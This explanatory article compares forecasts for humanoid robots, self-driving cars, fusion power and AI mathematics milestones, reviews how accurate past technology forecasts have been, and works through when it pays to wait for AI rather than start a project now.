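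Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the robot maker iRobot, is the best-known sceptic. He predicts that the hands of robots in real use will still be far worse than human hands after 2036, and that walking humanoids will be too dangerous to work close to people unless engineers find new mechanical designs. His main argument is that developers mostly train robot hands on video, which doesn't record touch, while a human hand has about 17,000 sensitive touch receptors. The argument is weaker for jobs that a camera can follow, such as turning a key, which a robot has already done without a sense of touch.

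Brooks also argues that each technology that reshaped the world economy needed more than 50 years of large-scale use to do so. One of his examples, container shipping, seems to have been faster. The first modern container ship sailed in 1956, and by the mid-1980s most countries had container ports. Even a similar 30-year spread starting today would last until 2056, well after the dates that robot makers give. Brooks has an interest too, because he has worked on wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids.

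Other roboticists were cautious before Astra. Modar Alaoui, founder of the Humanoids Summit held in California in December 2025, said many researchers now believed that humanoids or other AI-driven machines would become normal, but that it would take a long time, according to *Учени*, the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's version of an Associated Press story. Researchers have also asked 65 AI experts how much of the time people spend on housework and care could be saved by machines within ten years. The average answer was 39%, with 44% for housework and only 28% for care, which would leave people doing most of the work.

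### The forecasts side by side

| Capability | Source | Date asked | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI (desk work only) | Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | 2050, if it comes before 2100 (80% likely); half of the probability lies between 2039 and 2065 |
| AI-discovered drugs | LEAP, experts | August–September 2025 | 25% of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040 |
| Driverless cars | Wladawsky-Berger, on LEAP experts | Summer 2025 | 20% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030 |
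| Robot under $20,000 that learns from video | Metaculus | July 2026 | 74% chance before 2030 |
| Household robot for various chores | Metaculus forecasters | December 2025 | Mid-2032 |
| Wiring a new house (demonstration) | Grace and colleagues | Late 2023 | About 2040 |
| A million robots of all kinds a month | *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Mid-2028, in a fast scenario |
| Humanoids on sale to the public | Elon Musk | January 2026 | Probably by the end of 2027 |
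| Versatile humanoids | Wang Xingxing | August 2026 | 2031–2036, if development is slow |
| Robot hands close to human ones | Brooks | Start of 2026 | After 2036 |
| Fusion plant supplying a grid | Fusion companies | 2026 | By the 2030s, say 71% of those that answered |
| Fusion in the world's energy mix | Alain Bécoulet of ITER | 2026 | 2090s |

Several of these forecasts could be right at once. Tesla could sell a humanoid in 2027, and its successors could still have clumsy hands in 2036. A fusion plant could supply a grid in 2038, though fusion might not become a significant source of the world's energy until the 2090s.

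Forecasters would still disagree even if they all forecast the same event. On robots, they mainly disagree about whether better general-purpose AI will overcome poor touch, broken wires and the shortage of training data. Wang's autumn comments suggest that it might, while Brooks expects hands to need new hardware and a different kind of data. If better AI is enough, robots should improve about as fast as language models, which were improving very fast in late 2026. Brooks's view implies that advances in mathematics or coding are weak evidence of when a robot plumber will arrive.

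The fusion forecasts depend much less on AI. Better AI could shorten the design work and bring forward both the developers' dates and Bécoulet's, but the two sides would still disagree about how long it takes to make a plant reliable.

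## How accurate have past forecasts been?

In recent years AI has reached milestones in mathematics and programming sooner than most forecasters expected, while self-driving cars and fusion power have repeatedly missed their developers' target dates by years. These examples exaggerate the difference between software and hardware forecasts. Forecasters have also greatly underestimated how fast some hardware would progress, above all solar panels, and part of the contrast comes from comparing a first success in one field with widespread use in another.

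### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Three years later, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares those answers with the forecasts.

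The biggest surprise came in July 2025, when AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI also did better than expected on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (general knowledge) and QuALITY (understanding long texts). The table shows the probability each group had given to the results AI achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
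|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results were independent, the chance of all four would be about one in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about one in 500 by the experts'. But anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI would have missed all four, so the table shows something closer to one large mistake than four separate ones.

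The same people were too optimistic about hardware. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, but the superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and the experts 60 times as much. These questions also differ from the AI ones because one laboratory can set a record score by succeeding once, while the price of hydrogen depends on many companies building plants and on governments continuing to subsidize them.

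Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. This was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no more accurate than extending the trend.

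A good short-term record was also a poor guide to whose long-term views to trust. The most and least accurate participants gave similar estimates of the risk of a catastrophe by 2100. Those questions were not about when technologies would arrive, but the result is a warning against trusting someone's fusion forecast for 2050 because their predictions for 2024 were good.

### Two famous problems, years early

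In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. In 2025 LEAP asked its panel whether AI would solve one or substantially help solve one. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The experts disagreed widely about 2030, with a quarter giving at least 50% and another quarter giving 10% or less.

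About a year later, on September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that some 10,000 AI agents had settled the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, using several million dollars of computing, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The agents built on a method that two Spanish mathematicians had spent years developing. An AI solution to the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

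Many panelists who gave low figures thought such proofs needed creative leaps that AI of that kind could not make. Others noted that people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. Some based their forecasts on the question's rules. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that LEAP's question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute accepts the solution, at least two years after publication. This rule justifies a low forecast for 2027, and Mayland gave that year only a 2% chance. It is a weaker reason for a low 2030 forecast, because a proof published by the end of 2028 could still qualify, so he gave 2030 a 40% chance, twice the panel's median.

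Mayland's main reason was a remark by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company might solve one of the problems within a year and a half. Many panelists either did not mention this or dismissed it as corporate talk. Hassabis's date was off by about two months, though a rival company solved the problem first.

LEAP's question is still formally open. The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award the Riemann prize, and its president, Martin Bridson, says the rules date from before AI, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Both proofs appeared in autumn 2026, so the two-year wait will end after 2027 and the 2027 question will resolve as "no". The experts' 10% forecast will then look slightly too high, even though AI had done the mathematics more than a year before the deadline.

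Other forecasts were no better. In November 2025, the median forecast of 61 people on Metaculus was that someone would solve the next Millennium problem in September 2031, according to the page for a question opened by the user isinlor (2020). In June 2026, the median forecast of 17 people was December 2035 on Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), which also requires publication in a journal. Some forecasters had expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unproven until 2035, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* (2026). A month before the proof, the mathematician Terence Tao suggested that people and AI might prove it by 2050.

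Events given a 20% chance should happen about one time in five, so one early success would be weak evidence of a mistake. Two such proofs within three months, after several groups had forecast that the first was years away, are much stronger evidence. But some of the error may have been about mathematics rather than AI. According to Understanding AI, Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a draft of his own Riemann proof, written without AI, months before Anthropic's announcement. In November mathematicians were still checking its 900 pages. If it is correct, the hypothesis would have been proved at about the same time without AI.

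### Software forecasts that lasted weeks

METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures programming skill by how long the tasks a model can complete would take a human expert. When a LEAP survey opened on April 20, 2026, the best model could do 1.5-hour tasks with 80% success. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert had also expected models to reach eight hours by 2030, about 2.4 doublings from 1.5 hours. The Mythos result completed the first of those doublings less than three weeks after the survey opened.

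An earlier round asked about LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% shortly after the survey closed. The set had only 15 problems, so the result is less dramatic than it sounds. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had solved three between them.

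Even people who measure AI for a living have underestimated its progress. A METR researcher made forecasts for 2026 on January 14. The next month, the researcher wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that the software forecasts already felt much too conservative.

### Promises about self-driving cars

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Rodney Brooks recalls a 1987 talk that showed a car driving itself on a motorway near Munich. He first rode in one of Google's self-driving cars in 2012. Around then, company leaders began to promise dates for self-driving cars.

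| Who and when | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012 | Ordinary people would be able to ride in self-driving cars within five years | Waymo, Google's sister company, opened driverless rides to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020 |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, 2016 | Most Lyft rides would be in self-driving cars within five years | Robotaxis provided about 0.27% of all US ride-hailing trips in late 2024 |
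| Ford, 2016 | Cars without steering wheels, built in large numbers for ride-hailing, by 2021 | Ford closed its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | In mid-2026, Tesla's robotaxis still had a human driver in the car or following behind, according to Brooks |

Brin's forecast was only about three years off because he predicted a first service, while the others predicted mass use, which is still far away. In 2025 Waymo served five major US cities, and it planned to reach ten in 2026. It had permission for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, but in May 2026 it stopped driving on freeways after several safety incidents.

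Waymo's cars also depend on people. When a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, the cars often asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to cross. The staff could not keep up, and waiting cars blocked junctions. The companies promised cars that need no human help, so Brooks does not think they have delivered, though a passenger who only wants to get across town might disagree.

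LEAP's median expert expected robotaxis to provide 7.3% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027, which would require their share to triple every year from late 2024. Mayland assumed the share would double every year, reaching 2.2% in 2027 and 17% in 2030. His 2030 figure is close to the experts' 20%, but he thinks they underestimated how long it takes to get regulatory approval city by city. If he is right about 2027, experts will again have overestimated how quickly self-driving cars would progress.

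### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

On January 1, 2018, Brooks responded to what he saw as hype by publishing dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and spaceflight, which he promised to check every year until 2050. In January 2026 he judged that they had held up well but he had been slightly too optimistic overall.

For example, he predicted that driverless taxis would not serve 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. In mid-2026 he marked this as correct, since Waymo could hardly go from ten cities to 50 in a year. He also marked as correct his prediction that, before 2028, no robot would be helping elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed. He says nobody has reliably demonstrated a robot doing even one of these tasks.

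This record is good evidence that the optimists of 2018 were wrong, but weaker evidence of Brooks's skill at dating events. Most of his predictions have the form "no earlier than" a certain year, and these count as correct even if the event never happens. He also gave no probabilities, so nobody can check whether events he considered likely happened more often than others. Predictions with a deadline are a harder test, and he has done worse on those. He expected space companies to fly tourists to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026, but one company stopped flying in 2024 to build new vehicles and the other paused its flights in January 2026. He expected a major city to ban human drivers from a large area by 2031, and now thinks this is unlikely.

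Brooks may also have been too cautious at least once. He predicted that before 2032, no driverless taxi in a major US city would let people choose any pickup and drop-off points, even within a limited area. Waymo's app already offers something close to this, although it dropped Brooks off somewhere other than his house.

### Seventy years of fusion dates

In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, chairing a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control fusion within two decades. Later forecasters had much more data, but most of their dates were also too early. The National Ignition Facility aimed by 2012 to get more energy out of its fuel than its lasers delivered, and did so in December 2022. When the members of the ITER project signed their agreement in 2006, they expected the machine's first plasma in 2016. Under the schedule adopted in 2024,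 research starts in 2034. Helion said in 2021 that its seventh prototype would produce net electricity in 2024, but no fusion machine had done so by December 2026. That is a reason to doubt Helion's promise to supply Microsoft with electricity from 2028.

Some old forecasts depended on conditions that were never met. In 1976 the US government's energy research agency published a fusion plan with five levels of funding. The plan projected a demonstration plant by about 1990 at the highest level, by about 2005 at a moderate level, and never at the lowest. From the late 1980s, US spending fell below even the lowest level, so the delay since then does not show whether the agency was right about the physics or the engineering.

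Claudia Kemfert's complaint that fusion has been "a few decades" away for 70 years is a fair description, but as a forecasting record it mixes failed predictions with plans that governments chose not to fund.

### Forecasts that went the other way

Solar panels are a clear case of hardware that improved faster than forecast. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power would fall in the 2010s. The projections averaged 2.6% a year, and none exceeded 6%. Costs actually fell about 15% a year. Over ten years, a 2.6% annual fall would cut costs by about 23%, while a 15% annual fall would cut them by about 80%.

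Rocket launches also grew faster than expected. SpaceX had launched its Falcon 9 rocket 46 times by January 2018 and 582 times by January 2026, so the total grew 37% a year. Brooks, who usually finds that hardware spreads slowly, wrote that he had not seen this coming. Falcon 9 had two advantages that fusion plants and household robots lack: its design was already proven by 2018, and SpaceX itself was the customer for about half of the later launches.

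In 2020, AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratories could measure them, decades earlier than many biologists had expected. This case is hard to classify because proteins are physical objects, but the work was mostly computing on existing laboratory data. Forecasters underestimated the speed of progress for much the same reason as they did in mathematics.

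Forecasts about intellectual tasks have sometimes expected progress too soon. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing to*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, whether they were made in the 1960s or the 2000s. More recently, a LEAP panelist pointed out that Anthropic's chief executive had expected AI to write 90% of code within six months, and that this had not happened on time. Forecasters have therefore only recently tended to underestimate AI in intellectual work, and they could overestimate it again if progress slowed.

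Investment can also rise or fall independently of capability. State of AI, which publishes a yearly report on the field, predicted that investment in humanoid robots would fall because companies could not find customers with a real use for them. Instead, it roughly doubled, from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025. State of AI's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* says the doubts about the product may still be right, but that it was a mistake to assume investors would wait for evidence.

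### Studies of older forecasts

Researchers have checked whole collections of old predictions to avoid relying on famous examples. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, and that short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Numerical methods were better than opinion at predicting when something would happen, while experts were better at predicting whether it would happen at all. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but the researchers could not explain why.

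In *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) checked predictions from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. They judged the predictions quite accurate overall, but those about gathering and processing information were much more accurate than those about equipment with physical effects, such as weapons and vehicles. This supports the idea that physical technology is harder to forecast, though armies also buy equipment for reasons that have little to do with what engineers can build.

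Hit rates depend heavily on whose predictions people check and how strictly they judge them. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems … Fine* (2022), Holden Karnofsky reported on more than 400 predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Of the predictions that assessors could clearly judge, about 45% were right, a respectable rate given that many looked decades ahead. The programmer Dan Luu assessed a different group of futurists the same year and found that most were right 10% of the time or less. Neither figure measures how likely a new prediction about robots is to be right.

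### Would robots follow the same pattern?

The evidence that forecasters tend to predict physical technology too early is weak. Their forecasts were too early for self-driving cars, fusion, hydrogen and carbon capture, and too late for solar panels. If errors in either direction were equally likely, at least four out of five forecasts would be too early 19% of the time. These five cases are also not a random sample, since people remember a failed prediction about robotaxis better than a dull prediction that came true.

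The forecasters also differed. Most of the wrong dates for cars and fusion came from people raising money for them, while the forecasts that underestimated progress in mathematics came from panels with nothing to sell. The tournament avoids this problem because the same people underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in hydrogen, but only a few of its 38 questions are relevant to the comparison.

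A better explanation of the pattern is that people misjudge the distance between a first success and widespread use. An AI needs to prove the Riemann hypothesis only once, and everyone can then download the proof. Engineers had a comparable first success with self-driving cars by 1987, when they had one that could drive itself on a motorway, but most of the famous mistaken forecasts about these cars were about reaching millions of passengers. The explanation also fits solar panels, which were already on sale and could be copied cheaply by factories. It does not explain the National Ignition Facility, which was ten years late with a first success.

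If the explanation is right, forecasts of when robots will first do a task may prove too late, now that general-purpose AI can control them. Robots have met most of Benjie Holson's household challenges much sooner than he expected. LEAP's experts were more cautious in 2025. The median expert predicted that half of the panel would say in 2030 that poor handling of the physical world was still a serious limitation of AI.

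Forecasts of how soon robots will be common are more likely to be too early. Brooks cites a humanoid company's chief executive who expects humanoid robots to be in 10% of US households by 2030. That would take about 13 million robots in the US alone, at least four times the number Denain and Rivière thought the world could clearly make per year by then, even if demand surged. Robots could still spread faster than robotaxis have, because many of their mistakes matter less. A robot that drops a towel can pick it up again, so a laundry could use one long before it was as reliable as a car has to be.

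## When is it better to wait for AI than to start now?

Waiting is better when the AI will probably arrive soon and a delay would do little harm. When the arrival date is very uncertain, it is usually safer to start with present methods and switch if the AI arrives. Planners can also split a project. They can postpone work that AI will do far more cheaply and start now on work that AI will need but cannot speed up, such as long tests.

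### Starships that overtake each other

In A. E. van Vogt's 1944 story "Far Centaurus", travellers reach a distant star and find people already living there, because faster ships left Earth later. Anyone planning a real voyage would face the same problem. Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight, gives the example of a probe travelling at 150 kilometres a second, roughly ten times as fast as the New Horizons probe at Pluto. It would take 12,000 years to reach Barnard's Star, six light years away, and a faster probe would almost certainly pass it on the way.

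If each generation puts off an interstellar trip because the next will have faster ships, nobody ever goes. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, called this the "incentive trap" and showed that waiting eventually stops helping. If speed doubles every 100 years and the trip would take 12,000 years at today's speed, the first century of waiting cuts the trip by 6,000 years. The eighth cuts it by only 47, so someone who leaves at the end of that century arrives later than someone who left at its start.

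| Departure | Length of trip | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 12,000 years | In 12,000 years |
| In 300 years | 1,500 years | In 1,800 years |
| In 635 years | About 145 years | In about 780 years |
| In 900 years | 23 years | In 923 years |

The third row is Kennedy's own result, which Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes. He assumed growth of 1.4% a year. If the energy available to a ship grows at that rate, its speed doubles about every 100 years, because energy rises with the square of speed.

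If progress stays on trend, no later ship will overtake travellers who leave at the best time. Kennedy also argued against waiting for a sudden breakthrough. He thought one unlikely because overall growth is the sum of progress in many fields, and he noted that leaving earlier might turn out to be better if growth slowed. His argument about breakthroughs fits rocket engines better than AI, which could speed up many fields at once.

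The best departure date depends heavily on the growth rate. Centauri Dreams' *The Incentive Trap* (2017) describes a later calculation by René Heller of the Max Planck Institute for Solar System Research. Heller drew a trend from an 1804 steam locomotive, at one metre a second, to the Voyager 1 spacecraft, at 17 kilometres a second. On that trend, speed doubled about every 15 years, and the best time to leave on Kennedy's trip would be in about 137 years, five centuries sooner than Kennedy calculated. Readers of the site objected that horses and sailing ships were faster than the first locomotives, and that spacecraft leaving Earth had hardly become faster since the 1960s. If they are right, delaying the trip because of this trend would gain nothing.

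### When to start a long computation

Computers were a better case for the calculation, because their speed did grow steadily for decades. In December 1999, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, asked when an astronomer with a fixed budget should buy a computer and start a long calculation. They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubled every 18 months. If the job would take N months on today's machine, and the astronomer waits s months before buying one, the job finishes after

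s + N / 2^(s/18) months

Each extra month of waiting costs a month, but it also makes the machine about 3.9% faster. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as 3.9% of the running time is more than one month, which means as long as the job would take more than about 26 months. For any doubling time T, the rule is to start when the job would take

T / ln 2, or about 1.44 × T

Waiting saves little time on jobs just above the limit. For a job that would take 41 months today, the best plan is to wait a year, which finishes it only about three months sooner. For a job that would take ten years today, the best plan is to wait 3.3 years, which finishes it 5.5 years from today.

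In a physical project, AI speeds up only part of the work. Take the ten-year project with four years of thinking and six of building and testing, and suppose AI halves the thinking time every year. The best plan is to wait about 1.5 years, think for 1.4, and then build and test for six. That takes 8.9 years instead of ten, so waiting saves little. Any building that does not depend on the design should start at once.

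Similarly, when prices are falling, a buyer should wait as long as the price drops by more in a year than the machine would earn. If a $23,000 humanoid kept getting cheaper as fast as Unitree's did between 2023 and 2025, waiting a year would save about $11,000, so buying now would make sense only if the robot would do more than $11,000 of useful work in that year.

The case for waiting fails if everybody follows it. A reader of Centauri Dreams recalled a calculation that took a $100,000 machine a year in 1982 and would later take a $400 home computer less than two hours. But computers improved because people kept buying the slow ones. Robots also get cheaper as factories make more of them, so if every firm in a country waits for better robots, they may wait longer than they expected.

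### How well does the rule work in practice?

The rule works only if the rate of progress is known and steady. *Simulations* (2012), a review of computer modelling, gives the same 26-month limit but warns that Moore's law, the trend it relies on, "is not a law but an extrapolation" that will fail at some point.

AI developers face the same choice when they train a large model, because a company that starts later can use better chips and methods. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues calculated in *The longest training run* (2022) how long a run can last before one started later overtakes it. Counting only better chips, the limit was 3.6 years. Including better training methods cut it to 1.2 years, and including growing budgets as well cut it to 6.5 months. Epoch AI later used newer data on chips and methods and got 8.6 months, with a range from 6.1 to 14.2. The 2022 estimates differ about sevenfold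 depending on which kinds of progress are included, even though researchers track AI progress closely.

Developers do not seem to time their runs this way. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* compared the theory with 95 past runs and found that the chips were on average about two and a half years out of date. New chips arrive in jumps every year or two, and the few developers who answered questions about timing said the jumps were too hard to predict. No run in the data lasted more than six months, which is within most of the calculated limits. The rule is therefore more useful for spotting a plan that is far too long than for choosing a starting date, and a planner waiting for household robots has a much less regular trend to work from.

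### Ordinary projects, and why they are not starships

Ethan Mollick of the Wharton business school applied the idea to ordinary work in *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation* (One Useful Thing). He had spent years building teaching games, including one that led teams through coming up with new ideas. Then GPT-4 proved better at this than most people, and he built a tool that produced a few dozen ideas in a couple of minutes, leading him to write that "we could have waited."

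Mollick suggests asking how long a project will take, how much better AI will be by then, and how much time the better AI would save. He also gives reasons to start now regardless of the answers. People who wait learn nothing in the meantime, and he could not have taught an AI to run his games without having built games himself. Waiting can also become an excuse for never starting, and AI may improve more slowly than expected.

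His readers found a larger problem. Kennedy (2013) noted that starship travellers' technology stays fixed once they leave. But a team already working can start using a new AI model the day it comes out. Suppose a project would take 18 months, and an AI that doubles the team's speed will arrive in six. The team finishes in 12 months if it starts now and switches to the AI when it arrives, and in 15 if it waits. Waiting still saves effort, since the team works for nine months instead of 12.

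One reader of One Useful Thing who was writing a novel found a compromise between waiting and starting now. The reader stopped writing scenes, which AI would probably soon do well, and made notes on the plot, characters and themes instead. The notes would be useful even if AI didn't improve, and if it did, it could draft the scenes from them.

Some parts of a physical project can be upgraded later, and others can't. The owner of a kitchen robot could install a better AI model overnight, but not better hands. Engineers could replace the control software of a fusion plant but could hardly replace its main magnets. The more of a project's money goes into parts that can't be changed later, the stronger the case for waiting.

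### An example with an uncertain date

Suppose a country wants to clean up an old industrial site. The work would take 20 years with present methods, or five with capable AI-driven robots. Nobody knows when such robots will exist, but the planners think there is a 20% chance that they arrive in five years, a 50% chance in 12, and a 30% chance in 50. (These numbers are invented.) To be cautious, the planners assume that the robots will need the full five years however much of the work people have already done.

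| Robots arrive in | Chance | Finish if the country waits | Finish if it starts now and switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 20% | 10 years | 10 years |
| 12 years | 50% | 17 years | 17 years |
| 50 years | 30% | 55 years | 20 years |
| Average | | 27 years | 16.5 years |

The median finish for waiting is 17 years, three years sooner than with present methods. A minister who looked only at the median would wait, and would have a 30% chance of finishing 35 years later than necessary. A project started now never finishes later than one that waits. If the robots only had to do what the early work left unfinished, at four times the speed, the average would fall to about 14.8 years.

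But starting now costs more. Suppose present methods cost 1 unit a year and the robots can do the whole job for 2. Starting now costs 7 units if the robots arrive in five years, 14 if they arrive in 12, and 20 if they arrive in 50, or 14.4 on average. Waiting costs 2. On average, the country would pay 12.4 more units to finish 10.5 years earlier, or about 1.2 units for each year. If these are the only two plans, waiting is better only if a year's delay does less than 1.2 units of harm. That might be true if the site is fenced off and nobody needs the land, but if poison is leaking into a city's drinking water, the country should start now.

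The ability to switch methods makes a large difference. If the country had to finish with the method it started with, as a starship does, starting now would cost 20 units and take 20 years. Waiting would then be better whenever delay costs less than about 2.6 units a year.

The chance of a very late arrival matters more than the median. Suppose the chances were 30%, 60% and 10%. The median arrival would still be 12 years away, but waiting would take only 3.5 years longer on average and would be the better plan unless a year's delay cost more than 3 units.

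### What it is worth to decide later

The country could also wait for a while, then start with present methods if the robots are not available by then.

| Plan | Average finish | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Start now, switch if robots arrive | 16.5 years | 14.4 units |
| Wait 5 years, then start if there are no robots | 18 years | 10.9 units |
| Wait 12 years, then start if there are no robots | 20.1 years | 7.4 units |
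| Wait for the robots, however long it takes | 27 years | 2 units |

If a year's delay costs 1.2 units, the first and last plans each cost about 34 units, including the cost of delay, while waiting 12 years and then deciding costs about 31.5. This is the best plan if a year's delay costs between about 0.8 and 1.7 units. If it costs more than 2.3 units, starting at once is best.

The saving of nearly 3 units is an example of *option value*, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. The standard theory comes from the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, whose 1994 work deals with irreversible investments. Suppose a hospital can install a conveyor system for $10 million. The system will be worth $15 million if delivery robots remain poor or $6 million if good ones soon replace it, with equal probability. If the hospital installs it now, it gains $0.5 million on average.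 But if the hospital will know within a year how good the robots are, it can wait and install the system only if they remain poor. It then gains $5 million half the time, or $2.5 million on average. Waiting is therefore better unless a year without the conveyors costs more than $2 million.

Waiting has this value only if the hospital learns something in time to use it. If robots were equally likely to succeed or fail over the next 30 years, and one year would not reveal which, the hospital would gain nothing by waiting that year.

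More uncertainty does not always favour waiting. Gries and Naudé (2022), in *Breakthroughs, Backlashes and Artificial General Intelligence*, applied the theory to companies that are trying to build AGI. At each moment a company can launch what it has, continue its research or give up. Its prospects can jump up after a breakthrough or down after a backlash, such as a new law. In the model, a company should launch only when the expected value of its future profits exceeds the total it has spent by a factor of

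β / (β − 1)

where β is a number greater than 1 that depends on how large and frequent the jumps are. If β is 3, the profits must be worth 1.5 times the spending. Gries and Naudé found that larger or more frequent jumps could make it better to launch either sooner or later, depending on whether good surprises outweighed bad ones. They also cite research which found that companies may put off adopting a technology when they don't know when its successor will arrive.

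### What should wait, and what should start

Most projects include some work that should wait for AI. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of searching for drug candidates by hand. If AI will soon make such searches much faster, extra work today matters only for the short period before then. The same is true of programming a robot by hand to do one household task. In both cases AI would probably redo the work quickly, and little of the original would remain in use.

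Even so, a quick first attempt is often worthwhile. *Which questions can't we punt* argues that researchers planning for advanced AI should postpone questions that later AI will answer better, but should still analyze them briefly in case postponing them is a mistake.

Work that brings benefits soon should usually start now, even if AI will eventually do it better. *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless*, an essay about charitable giving, points out that even if AI eradicated malaria in five years, protecting people until then would still be worth a great deal. A commenter added that insecticide-treated bed nets last only about three years, so AI should affect a donor's decision only if it will change things within about four. But a twenty-year investment might lose its value long before it had paid for itself.

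Work that AI cannot speed up much should also start early if it will be needed whether people or AI do the rest. Forethought lists new institutions, treaties and training for the people who will have to make decisions. The essay on charity adds changing laws and public attitudes, especially where opponents will also have AI. For example, a developer might use AI to write a better application to build a power plant, but the neighbours could use it to write better objections.

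Some work becomes more valuable because AI is coming. Suppose a plant takes ten years to design and its site takes three years to approve, and both can happen at once. Applying early saves no time, because the design takes longer anyway. If AI cuts the design time to six months, a site that already has approval saves two and a half years. This is possible only where regulators will consider a site without a finished design. In the United States they do so for nuclear fission plants. The approval lasts 10 to 20 years, and it may be worth little if it expires before the AI arrives.

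Test sites are similar. If engineers need five years to find out how a metal withstands the neutrons from fusion, and they start testing ten promising alloys now, an AI that arrives in five years could use the results immediately. The AI might choose an alloy that nobody had tested, but if there is a 40% chance that it chooses one of the ten, testing them now saves two years on average. A planner who would pay 1.2 units to avoid a year's delay should pay up to 2.4 units for the tests.

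Data can have the same kind of value, and Forethought suggests that collecting good data early could also bring useful AI to a field sooner. But some data stays useful longer than other data. A measurement of neutron damage will still be true in 30 years, and so will the medical history of a patient whose blood a laboratory has frozen every year. Recordings of people steering a particular robot arm may be worth much less once a general-purpose model can learn to use a new arm without them, as GPT-6 Astra has begun to do.

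## How should a long plan treat an arrival date nobody knows?

Planners should prepare for the whole range of plausible dates instead of picking one. They can start with work that is worth doing whenever the technology arrives, spend a little to keep other options open, and decide in advance when they will stop waiting and build something else. Governments and companies already have long plans that depend on future technology, and in some cases the people a delay would hurt had no say in the plan.

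### Why a single date misleads

The philosopher Toby Ord argues for planning this way in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, which is about transformative AI. He loosely defines this as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median forecast is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years from now.

Ord's range is wide because well-informed people disagree so much. Anyone with a narrow range must be confident that most of the others are wrong. Many of these well-informed people also have wide ranges. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks 2028 is the most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all mental work, but he sees only a 27% chance that it will arrive by then. His median is 2030, and he gives a 10% chance that it will take more than about 25 years.

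Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast by US presidential terms, giving a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. An official who prepared only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one. Ord adds that most people hear "four years" as "three to five years" and start complaining once the named year has passed.

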